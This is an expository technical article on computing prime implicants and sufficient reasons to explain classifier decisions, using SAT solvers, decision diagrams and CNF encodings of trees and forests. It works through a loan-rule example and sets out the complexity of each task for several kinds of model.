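# Computing Prime Implicants with SAT Solvers and Tractable Circuits to Explain Learned Models

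## Prime implicants and the decisions of a classifier

A prime implicant of a Boolean function is a minimal set of input values that forces the function to output true. If any value is removed from the set, some setting of the unfixed inputs makes the output false. Engineers have computed prime implicants since the 1950s to simplify switching circuits. Prime implicants later found use in fault diagnosis and reliability analysis, and since about 2018 researchers have used them to explain the decisions of machine-learning models. A classifier that sorts inputs into two classes using true-or-false features is a Boolean function, however it computes its output, so its prime implicants are reasons that guarantee its decisions.

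There are two main ways to compute prime implicants. Some programs shrink a candidate through a series of calls to a satisfiability (SAT) solver. Others first translate the function into a decision diagram or a similar circuit and compute the prime implicants from that. Liem and Dubslaff (2026), in *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants*, call the two approaches search-based and symbolic. A toy example is enough to introduce the few terms needed for both.

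### A loan rule and its vocabulary

Suppose a bank decides on loans from three yes/no features. The variable x is true if the applicant has a job, y if the applicant's income is high, and z if someone stands as guarantor. An applicant with a job gets the loan if the income is high. An applicant without a job gets it if there is a guarantor. As a formula, with ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

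f = (x ∧ y) ∨ (¬x ∧ z)

The decision tree for this rule tests x at the root, then y on the "job" branch and z on the "no job" branch. Two of its four leaves approve the loan.

A *literal* is a variable or its negation, such as x or ¬x. A *term* is an AND of literals (x ∧ y, or xy for short), and a *clause* is an OR of literals. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, like the one above. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses. The loan rule can also be written in CNF, as (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ z).

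A term is an *implicant* of f if f is true on every input that agrees with the term. The term xyz is an implicant, since the only applicant who fits it gets the loan. The term xy is also an implicant. An implicant is *prime* if removing any one of its literals leaves a term that is not an implicant. Testing these single removals is enough to rule out every smaller subset of the literals. Adding literals to an implicant always gives another implicant, because the longer term fits only inputs that the shorter one fits. So if any smaller subset were an implicant, some subset with just one literal missing would be one too. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, note that this observation is at the core of the algorithms for computing explanations.

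Prime implicants that explain the same decision can differ in length. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes a small university-admissions classifier with four features: work experience, first application, entrance exam and grades. For an applicant who is positive on all four, work experience and good grades together guarantee admission. Work experience, a first application and a passed exam also guarantee it, but no two of those three are enough. Both sets are therefore prime, one with two literals and one with three. If a classifier accepts everybody, its only prime implicant is the empty term, because no feature matters.

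A *prime implicate*, the dual of a prime implicant, is a clause that f implies but would no longer imply if any literal were removed. The loan rule has three prime implicates. Two are the clauses of its CNF, and the third is y ∨ z, which holds because everyone who gets a loan has a high income or a guarantor.

### What a SAT solver takes and returns

A SAT solver takes a formula in CNF and searches for an assignment, a choice of true or false for each variable, that makes every clause true. It returns such an assignment if one exists and otherwise reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every formula. Anyone can check a returned assignment against the clauses. For an unsatisfiable formula, most solvers also return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the clauses that is contradictory by itself but not necessarily the smallest such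 subset.

A term t is an implicant of f exactly when t ∧ ¬f is unsatisfiable, that is, when no input that fits the term is classified "no". Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use this test for classifiers. For the loan rule, ¬f in CNF is (¬x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬z). To test xyz, we run the solver on those two clauses plus the one-literal clauses x, y and z. They are unsatisfiable, and one possible core is x, y and (¬x ∨ ¬y). Since z is not in the core, xy alone forces approval. But y alone is not an implicant, because the solver finds the assignment x = 0, y = 1, z = 0, a person with a high income but no job and no guarantor, whom the bank turns down.

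### The implicant that no path contains

With three variables one can find all the prime implicants of the loan rule by hand. The bank refuses four of the eight possible applicants. Writing the values in the order x, y, z, these are 000, 010, 100 and 101. Every single literal fits at least one of them (z, for instance, fits 101), so no single literal is an implicant. There are twelve terms with two literals. Nine of them fit a refused applicant, and three do not:

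- xy: a job and a high income
- ¬xz: no job, but a guarantor
- yz: a high income and a guarantor

The implicants with three literals describe the four approved applicants. Each of these implicants contains one of the shorter terms, so none is prime, and the list of prime implicants is complete.

The first two entries are the approving paths of the decision tree. The term yz does not correspond to any path, because every path starts with the test on x and so contains x or ¬x. It still guarantees approval, because an applicant with a high income and a guarantor reaches one approving leaf with a job and the other without one. Reading the explanation off such an applicant's path would wrongly include employment status as part of the reason, since the loan would have been approved either way.

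Tree paths can also be too long to be good explanations. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, take the function (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄) and a tree for it that has no removable nodes. The input 1, 0, 1, 1 follows a path that tests all four variables, although x₃ ∧ x₄ is enough to make the function true. When the same pattern is extended to n variables, the path can have n literals while the prime implicant still has two. This happens even though the tree is as small as it can be. Some functions have no decision tree whose paths are all minimal.

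### Every rule for a class, or the reasons for one decision

One can ask for all prime implicants of a classifier, which are the minimal rules that lead to a "yes", or only for those that agree with a given input. The second set can be much smaller. Shih and colleagues called its members *PI-explanations*, and Darwiche and Hirth (2020) renamed them *sufficient reasons* in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes that others call them *abductive explanations*. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) describes being a prime implicant as a global property of the classifier, whereas an abductive explanation is local because it must also be true of the instance being explained.

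For an applicant with x = y = z = 1, the sufficient reasons are xy and yz. The third prime implicant, ¬xz, is also a valid rule of the bank, but it does not apply to this applicant because it requires x = 0.

A refusal needs one more step. No prime implicant of f can agree with a refused applicant, since it would force a "yes". The reasons for a "no" are the prime implicants of the negated function ¬f, which for the loan rule are x¬y, ¬x¬z and ¬y¬z. Each is the negation of one of the three prime implicates above. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) uses the name *counterexamples* for these negated implicates, because each one describes a set of inputs on which the "yes" is ruled out. All eight applicants fit in one table:

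| x (job) | y (income) | z (guarantor) | Decision | Path in the tree | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | ¬x¬z | ¬x¬z, ¬y¬z |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | ¬xz | ¬xz |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | ¬x¬z | ¬x¬z |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | ¬xz | ¬xz, yz |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | x¬y | x¬y, ¬y¬z |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | x¬y | x¬y |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | xy | xy |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | xy | xy, yz |

Every row has at least one sufficient reason, and no reason appears in both a "yes" row and a "no" row. Darwiche and Hirth prove that both facts hold for any Boolean classifier. Two applicants can get the same answer for entirely different reasons, as 001 and 110 do.

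In the loan example the answers to the two questions differ by one rule, but the gap is wider on a trained model. Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, to predict the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 key votes, with 91% accuracy. They counted 506 PI-explanations over all possible voting records. For one Republican congressman, whom the model classified correctly, there were 30. The two shortest had nine votes each, and fixing either set of nine determined the classification regardless of his other seven votes. Thirty explanations are still too many for most readers, but an algorithm has far fewer to compute than if it had to find all 506, and the total number of prime implicants can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

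The restriction to yes/no features is mostly for convenience. The definitions also apply when a literal is a condition such as "outlook = overcast" or "age ≤ 25".

### From inference to circuits to classifiers

Archie Blake came to prime implicants through logical inference. His 1937 dissertation at the University of Chicago studied a standard form for Boolean formulas, the OR of all prime implicants. *Frank Markham Brown's Boolean Reasoning* (Saukkonen, 2005), a review of a textbook built on this form, explains that its purpose was to draw conclusions from premises. Each premise is written as an expression that must equal zero, so "if P then Q" becomes P¬Q = 0 and "if Q then R" becomes Q¬R = 0. Combining the two left-hand sides yields P¬R = 0, or "if P then R". Repeating this step until nothing new appears produces a formula that represents everything that follows from the premises.

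The philosopher W. V. Quine wanted to find the shortest DNF equivalent to a given formula. Any shortest DNF consists of prime implicants, so the first step is to find them. The method in *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions* (Quine, 1952) required expanding the formula so that every term contained every variable. *A Way to Simplify Truth Functions* (Quine, 1955) removed the need for this expansion, and its step for combining terms is still called *consensus*. In a note added to the paper, Quine credited the result to Edward Samson and Burton Mills, who had presented it in an Air Force memorandum of April 1954.

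The consensus method needs two operations on a DNF:

1. Drop any term that contains all the literals of another term. (If a single literal a stands as a term by itself, also delete ¬a from the other terms.)
2. If one term contains a variable and another contains its negation, join what is left of the two terms and add the result. Skip this if the result contains some variable both plain and negated, or if it contains all the literals of a term already in the list.

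On the loan rule, the procedure takes one step. It starts with xy ∨ ¬xz and drops nothing, because neither term contains the other. The two terms clash on x, so the procedure removes x from one and ¬x from the other and joins the remainders to get yz. The list is now xy ∨ ¬xz ∨ yz. The new term clashes with neither of the old ones, and no term contains another, so the procedure stops. The result is the same three prime implicants found earlier by checking every term.

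Adding yz was safe because any input that satisfies it already satisfies xy if x is true and ¬xz if x is false. To show that the method never stops too early, Quine supposes that some prime implicant is still missing from the list. He takes a longest term that includes all the missing implicant's literals, uses only the formula's variables and contains no listed term. This term must leave some variable a undecided, because a complete assignment that makes the formula true would contain a listed term. Since no longer term meets the conditions, adding either a or ¬a must produce a term that contains a listed one. The two listed terms found this way clash on a, so one of the method's operations still applies. In the loan rule, the missing implicant is yz. Its extension xyz contains xy, its extension ¬xyz contains ¬xz, and the consensus of xy and ¬xz is yz.

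Circuit designers took up Quine's method at once. *Minimization of Boolean Functions* (McCluskey, 1956) was written with telephone exchanges, digital computers and machine-tool controls in mind, where a shorter formula can mean less equipment. It turned Quine's procedure into a table of binary strings that a computer could process, and the result is now known as the Quine–McCluskey algorithm. The algorithm lists the inputs on which the function is true, then repeatedly merges pairs of strings that differ in one position, putting a dash in that position. The strings that never merge are the prime implicants. For the loan rule, the inputs are 001, 011, 110 and 111. Merging gives 0-1, -11 and 11-, which cannot be merged further, so the prime implicants are ¬xz, yz and xy.

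The second half of the algorithm picks the fewest prime implicants that together cover all the true inputs. Only 0-1 covers 001, and only 11- covers 110. Those two also cover the other two true inputs, so the minimum formula is xy ∨ ¬xz, which leaves out yz. Dropping yz saves a gate in a circuit, but it is a mistake when explaining decisions. Darwiche and Hirth warn that a set of prime implicants that covers the function may omit some prime implicants, and explanations drawn from the set are then incomplete. A bank that kept only the minimum formula could not tell an applicant with a high income and a guarantor that employment was irrelevant. In this respect explanation is closer to Blake's problem than to McCluskey's, and software written for circuit minimisation needs some care before it is reused for explanation.

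After circuit design and before classifiers, prime implicants were used in other fields. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) lists model-based diagnosis, where they describe which components could account for a fault, and reliability analysis, where they are the smallest combinations of events that make a system fail. The same paper also uses an older idea from circuit design. McCluskey's tables had special entries for input combinations that can never occur, which the designer may set to whatever gives the simplest result. Classifiers also have impossible inputs, and taking them into account can shorten the reasons for a decision.

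In 2018, Shih and colleagues applied prime implicants to learned classifiers. They translated a Bayesian network classifier into an ordered decision diagram, a shared graph that tests the features in a fixed order, and computed the explanations from the diagram. Later that year, Ignatiev and colleagues objected that such diagrams can be exponentially large and that the translation was specific to Bayesian networks. Their method needs no diagram and works for any model that can be written as a set of constraints, provided a solver can decide whether a given set of feature values entails the prediction. They tested it on neural networks, and one of the solvers they used was for mixed integer linear programming (linear constraints over real and whole numbers).

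## How many prime implicants there are and what each task costs

A user of either method can ask for one prime implicant, the shortest, a few of them, or the complete list. The voting classifier with its 16 features had 506 PI-explanations, which a computer can list easily, but some functions of 21 features have hundreds of millions. Listing all of those takes too long with any algorithm because the output itself is so large.

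### How long the list can get

The parity function, which is true when an odd number of its n variables are true, is a simple example of a function with exponentially many prime implicants. Changing any one variable changes the output, so a term that omits a variable can't guarantee that the output is true. Every prime implicant therefore contains all n variables, and there is one for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs with an odd number of true variables. With 30 variables, there are 536,870,912 prime implicants. None would help a reader, because each one restates a complete input.

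Majority votes look more like real classifiers. Suppose a model has 21 yes/no features and accepts an input when at least 11 are true. Any 11 true features force acceptance and 10 are not enough, so each set of 11 features gives one prime implicant, for a total of 352,716. Yet a small circuit can represent this model. An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) only needs to track how many features so far were true and how many were false. Each count runs from 0 to 10 before the vote is settled, so the OBDD has 11 × 11 = 121 decision nodes. The number of sufficient reasons for a single decision depends on how close the vote was. An input with exactly 11 true features has one, an input with 15 has 1,365, and an input with all 21 has 352,716.

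A function of n variables has at most 3ⁿ prime implicants, since a term can contain each variable plain, negated or not at all. Chandra and Markowsky (1978), in *On the Number of Prime Implicants*, proved that the maximum is at most on the order of 3ⁿ/√n, and that some functions have on the order of 3ⁿ/n. One such function accepts an input when at least a third of the variables are true and at least a third are false. Each of its prime implicants requires n/3 variables to be true and another n/3 to be false. With six variables, the function has 90 prime implicants but accepts only 50 of the 64 inputs. With 21 variables, it has 399,072,960 prime implicants.

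The maximum is lower for short formulas. A DNF with m terms has at most 2ᵐ − 1 prime implicants. Three groups found this limit independently, according to *On k-term DNF with the Largest Number of Prime Implicants* (Sloan, Szörényi and Turán, 2008). The loan rule reaches the limit, with two terms and three prime implicants. A decision tree with m approving leaves can be written as a DNF with m terms, one for each path to an approving leaf, so the limit holds for trees too.

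How many prime implicants a CNF can have depends on the length of its clauses. If no clause contains a variable both plain and negated, a term is an implicant of a CNF exactly when it contains a literal from every clause, because a clause with no literal in the term can still be false. In the loan rule's CNF, (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ z), the term yz takes y from the first clause and z from the second. A k-CNF is a CNF whose clauses have at most k literals. *On the Structure and the Number of Prime Implicants of 2-CNFs* (Talebanfard, 2014) shows that a 2-CNF on n variables has at most about 3^(n/3) prime implicants, and that some have that many. One example splits the variables into groups of three and requires at least two true variables in each group, written as (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ z). Any of three pairs of true variables satisfies a group, so 30 variables and 30 clauses give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 prime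 implicants.

For longer clauses, *A Generalization of the Satisfiability Coding Lemma and Its Applications* (Mossé, Sha and Tan, 2022) proves an upper bound of n · 3^(n(1−c/k)) on the number of prime implicants of a CNF with n variables and at most k literals per clause, where c is a positive constant. The proof compresses each prime implicant into a string. It goes through the variables in random order, writing 1, 0 or * (for "absent") for each and simplifying the formula along the way. Every literal in a prime implicant has some clause that it alone satisfies, since otherwise one could drop it. If the literal's variable comes last among the variables in that clause, the clause has by then shrunk to a single literal, so a decoder can infer the value and the string can omit the symbol. This happens with probability at least 1/k. A prime implicant with j literals therefore needs at most n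 − j/k symbols on average, and there are not many strings that short.

The bound is close to the best possible, because Talebanfard had already constructed k-CNFs with 3^(n(1−O(log k)/k)) prime implicants. Mossé and colleagues also turned the proof into an algorithm that lists all the prime implicants, the first for k-CNFs with a better asymptotic guarantee than trying all 3ⁿ terms. The algorithm is only of theoretical interest for now, because its running time includes a factor of n^(2k+2). For 20 variables and three-literal clauses, that factor is 25.6 billion, while there are only about 3.5 billion terms to try.

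### One reason, or the shortest one

With counts like these, most users will settle for one prime implicant. The basic operation is to test whether a given term is an implicant, which is coNP-complete for an arbitrary formula. A "no" can be proved with a single input that fits the term and that the function rejects, but nobody knows of a short proof for every "yes". Checking that the implicant is also prime takes one more test per literal, with that literal removed, and each of these must come out "no". *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 result of Izza and Marques-Silva that testing whether a term is a prime implicant is Dᵖ-complete for random forests, which decide by majority vote among decision trees. Problems in Dᵖ pair one NP question with one coNP question.

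Finding even one prime implicant of a general formula is NP-hard. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) gives two reasons. A formula has a prime implicant only if it is satisfiable, so an algorithm that finds one also solves SAT. And if the prime implicant is the empty term, the formula is true on every input, which is just as hard to establish.

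Explaining a given decision doesn't require a search for a starting implicant, because the input, written as a term with n literals, is already an implicant of the function or of its negation. One can drop its literals one at a time and keep each deletion that leaves an implicant. This takes n tests, so a model with 50 features needs at most 50 solver calls. The result is a minimal reason, but which one depends on the order of deletion. For the admissions applicant who was positive on every feature, dropping the grades first leads to the reason with three features instead of the one with two.

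Finding a shortest reason takes much more computation than finding a minimal one. With 20 features, 20 tests produce some minimal reason, but ruling out every five-feature reason by brute force takes 15,504 tests, one for each set of five. Umans proved around 2000 that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide, given a DNF, an implicant of it and a number d, whether some d or fewer of the implicant's literals still form an implicant. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if a SAT solver answered every question instantly. The shortest-reason problem has this form because one guesses a small set of literals and then checks it by ruling out all counterexamples, which is itself hard. For some constant δ > 0, even finding a reason within a factor n^δ of the shortest is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

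Bassan and colleagues extended Umans's theorem to ensembles by showing how to turn any DNF into a majority vote of small decision trees or of linear models. They also found a technical gap in earlier attempts to prove the same hardness result by a different method, so older papers are unreliable references for this claim.

### Some or all

Because the list can be exponentially long, no algorithm can always finish it in time polynomial in the input size. The usual measure is therefore *output-polynomial time*, which means that the total running time is bounded by a polynomial in the input size and the number of solutions. *Enumeration Complexity* (2023) recommends this measure when someone needs every solution, for example to build an exhaustive library.

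Such an algorithm may print nothing until it finishes, which doesn't help a person who wants only three reasons. *Incremental polynomial time* covers that case. *On The Complexity of Enumeration* (2017) defines it as producing k different solutions in time polynomial in k and the input size, for every k up to the number of solutions. When one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, this amounts to being able to extend any partial list by one solution, or establish that the list is complete, in polynomial time.

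Unless P = NP, no algorithm achieves either guarantee for the prime implicants of a general formula. Suppose a program listed them in at most (size + number of solutions)² steps, and we ran it for a million steps on a CNF of size 1,000. If the formula is unsatisfiable, it has no prime implicants, so the program will have finished with an empty list. If it is satisfiable, the program will have printed something or will still be running. The run therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable, and the same argument with any polynomial bound would put SAT in P. It also rules out the incremental guarantee, which would bound the time needed to find the first prime implicant or report that none exists.

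Checking whether a DNF is satisfiable is easy, so the argument for DNFs uses a different problem, deciding whether a DNF is true on every input, which is coNP-complete. A DNF that is always true has exactly one prime implicant, the empty term. A fast program for listing prime implicants would have to print that term and stop by a known deadline, so running it until then would decide whether the DNF is always true.

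The argument does not apply to decision trees and OBDDs, for which both questions are easy. De Colnet and Marquis prove that one can list all prime implicants of these, and of the more general decision-DNNF circuits, in incremental polynomial time, though listing only the sufficient reasons for one decision appears to be harder.

### How the cost depends on the model

The table shows how much computation each task takes for a model with yes/no features and two classes. The third and fourth columns concern the reasons for one input. The number of features is n. "Hard" means that a polynomial-time algorithm for the task would imply P = NP.

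| Model | Test a term | Find one minimal reason | Is there a reason with at most d features? | List all prime implicants in output-polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any formula | coNP-complete | hard; n tests are enough | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | not unless P = NP |
| CNF, "yes" decisions | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | not unless P = NP |
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | yes |
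| OBDD | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | yes |
| Tree ensemble | coNP-complete | hard; n tests are enough | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | not unless P = NP |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | hard; n tests are enough | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | not unless P = NP |

The CNF row covers only "yes" decisions because it relies on the rule that an implicant of a CNF must contain a literal from every clause. The shortest reason for a "yes" is the smallest set of the input's literals that includes one from each clause, and finding it is a classic NP-complete covering problem. A reason for a "no" is an implicant of the negated function, which is a DNF, so Umans's theorem applies instead.

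Finding a shortest reason is hard even for a single decision tree. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) separates two versions of the problem. In the first, the input is given, and deciding whether at most d of its features are enough to determine the tree's output is NP-hard. This remains true when every path tests the features in the same order, and because such a tree is easy to turn into an OBDD, the problem is NP-hard for OBDDs too. In the second, no input is given, and the task is to find a shortest implicant of the whole tree, which is a shortest rule for the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for this would imply FPT = W[1], which is a different assumption from P = NP but one that most researchers consider about as unlikely. If only short reasons matter, brute force works, since there are 161,700 ways to choose three features out of 100 and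 each test on a tree is fast.

By contrast, finding the smallest *change* that flips a tree's decision takes polynomial time. For each leaf with the opposite answer, an algorithm can count the features on its path whose values differ from the input, then pick the leaf with the lowest count. The applicant with a job, a high income and a guarantor differs from the refusing path ¬x¬z in two features and from x¬y in one, so losing the high income is the smallest change that leads to a refusal.

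Explanations can be hard to compute even for models that people call interpretable. A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules with a default answer. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding a single minimal reason for a given input is coNP-hard for decision sets, even when every rule has a bounded number of conditions.

For tree ensembles, the number of trees matters much more than their size. An input lands in exactly one leaf of each tree, so one way to test a term is to go through every choice of one leaf per tree, discard the choices that contradict the term or one another, and look for one that produces the other answer. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, while a hundred trees with eight leaves each give 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. With a fixed number of trees, both the test and the search for one minimal reason take polynomial time. With an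 unlimited number of trees, both are hard even if each tree is very small. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally better than many shallow ones. These are worst-case results, though, and a SAT solver does not enumerate the combinations one by one.

In a single linear model, each feature contributes a fixed amount to a score, so keeping the features whose loss would hurt the score most gives a shortest reason in polynomial time. With two linear models, testing a term is coNP-complete, because together they can force a weighted sum to equal one exact value, and deciding whether some selection of numbers adds up to an exact total is NP-complete. With five linear models, the shortest-reason problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

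Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the majority label of its k closest training examples, show a similar jump in complexity. When the features are yes/no and distance is the number of features that differ, *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) proves that the shortest-reason problem is NP-complete for k = 1 and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for every odd k ≥ 3. With real-valued features and Euclidean distance, the problem is NP-complete for every odd k.

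### Reasons that hold only with high probability

Some recent complexity results are not about prime implicants but about a looser kind of explanation, the local δ-sufficient reason. This is a set of an input's features that preserves the decision with probability at least δ when the other features vary at random. A sufficient reason is the special case δ = 1. Lower thresholds give shorter explanations, but adding a literal to a δ-sufficient reason does not always give another one, as it does with implicants. Take the applicant x = y = z = 1 under the loan rule, and let the unfixed features be true or false with equal chance. Fixing the guarantor alone gives approval with probability 0.75. Fixing the job as well lowers this to 0.5, because someone with a job and a guarantor needs a high income. Removing features one by one therefore no longer guarantees minimality, and finding a subset-minimal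 δ-sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that a "global" version of the problem is much easier. The task is to find a set of features, without values, that preserves the decision with probability at least δ on average over all inputs. This takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, and also for neural networks and tree ensembles if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. Ordyniak and colleagues instead use "global" for an implicant, which gives each of its features a definite value. In Bassan, Huang and Katz's version, there is exactly one minimal set at δ = 1, consisting of every feature that ever affects the output. For the loan rule it is {x, y, z}, although each of the rule's three prime implicants has only two literals.

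## Writing a learned model as a formula

Each test in the cost table checks whether some input fits a term but gets the other answer. To check this with a SAT solver, one has to write the model as a CNF, which usually has more variables than the model has features. The *input variables* stand for the features, and the *auxiliary variables* stand for values the model computes on the way to an answer, such as the vote of a single tree. One auxiliary variable, o, stands for the answer itself.

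According to *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026), such an encoding T must meet two conditions for every setting of the input variables. At least one setting of the auxiliary variables must satisfy T with o equal to the model's answer, and none may satisfy T with o equal to the opposite answer.

### Decision trees

A decision tree over yes/no features is the OR of its paths to "yes" leaves, which is a DNF. Its CNF is just as easy to read off. An input gets a "yes" exactly when it follows no path to a "no" leaf, so *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based Approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (2022) negates each path to a "no" leaf and joins the results with AND. In the loan tree, these paths are x¬y and ¬x¬z, and their negations are the clauses (¬x ∨ y) and (x ∨ z), which make up the CNF used earlier. Negating the paths to "yes" leaves instead gives a CNF for ¬f. A tree with 200 leaves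 therefore needs at most 199 clauses for either f or ¬f, and no auxiliary variables.

### The Tseitin encoding of the loan rule

Other models don't convert so easily. To turn a DNF into a CNF without new variables, one multiplies it out, which produces a clause for every way of picking one literal from each term. Twenty terms with three literals each give 3²⁰ clauses, or about 3.5 billion. *Mining to Compact CNF Propositional Formulae* (2013) describes the standard remedy, the *Tseitin encoding*, which gives each part of the formula its own variable. For the loan rule, (x ∧ y) ∨ (¬x ∧ z), it takes three definitions:

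1. a ↔ (x ∧ y), which becomes (¬a ∨ x), (¬a ∨ y) and (a ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y).
2. b ↔ (¬x ∧ z), which becomes (¬b ∨ ¬x), (¬b ∨ z) and (b ∨ x ∨ ¬z).
3. o ↔ (a ∨ b), which becomes (¬o ∨ a ∨ b), (o ∨ ¬a) and (o ∨ ¬b).

These nine clauses are the encoding T. For a formula as small as the loan rule, the encoding is longer than the plain CNF, but its size grows only in proportion to the formula's. The encoding of the DNF with twenty terms has 101 clauses.

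An applicant's values of x, y and z determine a, b and o, so the nine clauses have exactly eight satisfying assignments, one per applicant. For example, the applicant with x = y = z = 1 has a = 1, b = 0 and o = 1. Adding the one-literal clause o leaves the four approved applicants, and adding ¬o leaves the four refused ones. To represent only the approvals, one can drop o and require a ∨ b. *Pruning Boolean d-DNNF Circuits Through Tseitin-Awareness* (2024) does this for a formula of the same shape and gets seven clauses.

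### Why the encoding has the wrong prime implicants

It is tempting to hand this CNF to a program that computes prime implicants and read the explanations off the result. For the loan rule, the seven-clause version has two prime implicants:

- x y a ¬b
- ¬x z ¬a b

Neither is a prime implicant of the bank's rule, because both contain variables that are not features of an applicant. Deleting a and b from them gives xy and ¬xz, which are prime implicants of the rule, but misses a third, yz.

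This happens because the encoding defines a and b. If a term left a free, one could take a satisfying assignment that fits the term and flip a, which would break the definition of a. The same holds for b, so every prime implicant of the encoding contains both auxiliary variables and fixes their values for every applicant who fits the term. The term yz fits an applicant with a job, for whom a = 1 and b = 0, and an applicant without one, for whom a = 0 and b = 1, so no single setting of a and b works for both.

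Deleting the auxiliary literals can also leave terms with unnecessary literals. The formula (x ∧ y) ∨ (¬x ∧ y) is equivalent to y, so its only prime implicant is y. Its encoding has two prime implicants, which become x ∧ y and ¬x ∧ y after the deletion. The remaining terms are always implicants of the model, but they may not be prime, and the list may be incomplete.

Prime implicates do not have this problem. *A framework for good SAT translations* (2014) proves that the prime implicates of a function are exactly the prime implicates of its encoding that contain no auxiliary variables. For the loan rule, these are the three found earlier. This difference between implicates and implicants is easy to miss when reusing software written for implicates.

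### The correct test

To check whether a term over the input variables guarantees a "yes", one gives the solver the term's literals, all the clauses of T, and the clause ¬o. The term is an implicant exactly when these are jointly unsatisfiable. For a "no" decision, o replaces ¬o.

For the term yz, the clause ¬o forces a and b to be false. With y true and a false, the clause (a ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y) forces x to be false. With z true and b false, the clause (b ∨ x ∨ ¬z) forces x to be true. This is a contradiction, so yz guarantees approval.

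A common mistake is to negate the whole encoding, "T and o", instead of only the answer, o. This negation is true whenever any definition in T fails, so the solver can always satisfy it by giving an auxiliary variable the wrong value. Ji and Darwiche (2026) point out in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* that an encoding can be false for an input that belongs to the class if the auxiliary variables have unsuitable values. With the faulty test, even the complete description of an approved applicant fails. For the applicant with x = y = z = 1, setting a = 0 makes the encoding false, so the solver reports a counterexample although none exists.

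Marques-Silva calls the clauses of T and the negated answer *hard*, because they always stay in place, and the feature values *soft*, because a search for a shorter reason may drop them. Each feature gets a switch variable hᵢ, which is true exactly when the feature matches its value in the input being explained. The feature can therefore take any value unless hᵢ is required to be true.

### Numeric and categorical features

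A decision tree or forest compares a numeric feature only with the thresholds that appear in its nodes, so two values between the same neighbouring thresholds follow the same paths. If a model tests age against 5 and 30, the intervals are up to 5, over 5 and up to 30, and over 30. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, introduce one variable for each interval and express every node's test as an OR of interval variables.

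A categorical feature gets one variable per value, and exactly one of these variables must be true. For a feature with the values red, green and blue, this *one-of-n constraint* is (r ∨ g ∨ b) ∧ (¬r ∨ ¬g) ∧ (¬r ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬g ∨ ¬b). With 26 values, it takes one long clause and 325 short ones. The constraint has to be hard, because without it the solver may return an input that is both red and blue, or has no colour.

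Another encoding uses a variable for each threshold, such as p for "age > 5" and q for "age > 30". It then needs the clause (¬q ∨ p), since anyone over 30 is also over 5. PyXAI's *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, a statement by the developers of an explanation tool, gives an example. Its model gives a positive answer if p ∧ ¬q or p ∧ ¬B, where B is a yes/no feature. The term q ∧ ¬B guarantees a positive answer, because q implies p. Without the linking clause, the solver rejects this term and returns a counterexample in which a person is over 30 but not over 5.

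The choice of literals also affects the explanations. For a person aged 25 for whom B is false, the same model has two minimal reasons with threshold literals, p ∧ ¬q and p ∧ ¬B. If each literal has to fix the exact value of a feature, the only minimal reason is "age = 25".

### Random forests and counting constraints

In a random forest, each tree votes for a class and the forest predicts the class with the most votes. The encoding has one auxiliary variable per tree, clauses that link each variable to the paths of its tree, and a *counting constraint*. This constraint requires at least or at most a certain number of the variables to be true.

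Izza and Marques-Silva work through a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease. The features are blocked arteries (p), good blood circulation (q), chest pain (r) and a weight over 75 (w). The variables t₁, t₂ and t₃ are true if the corresponding tree votes "yes". Every path becomes one clause:

| Tree | Votes "yes" if | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p and r | (¬p ∨ ¬r ∨ t₁), (¬p ∨ r ∨ ¬t₁), (p ∨ ¬t₁) |
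| 2 | ¬q and w | (¬q ∨ ¬t₂), (q ∨ ¬w ∨ t₂), (q ∨ w ∨ ¬t₂) |
| 3 | q and p, or ¬q and r | (¬q ∨ ¬p ∨ t₃), (¬q ∨ p ∨ ¬t₃), (q ∨ ¬r ∨ t₃), (q ∨ r ∨ ¬t₃) |

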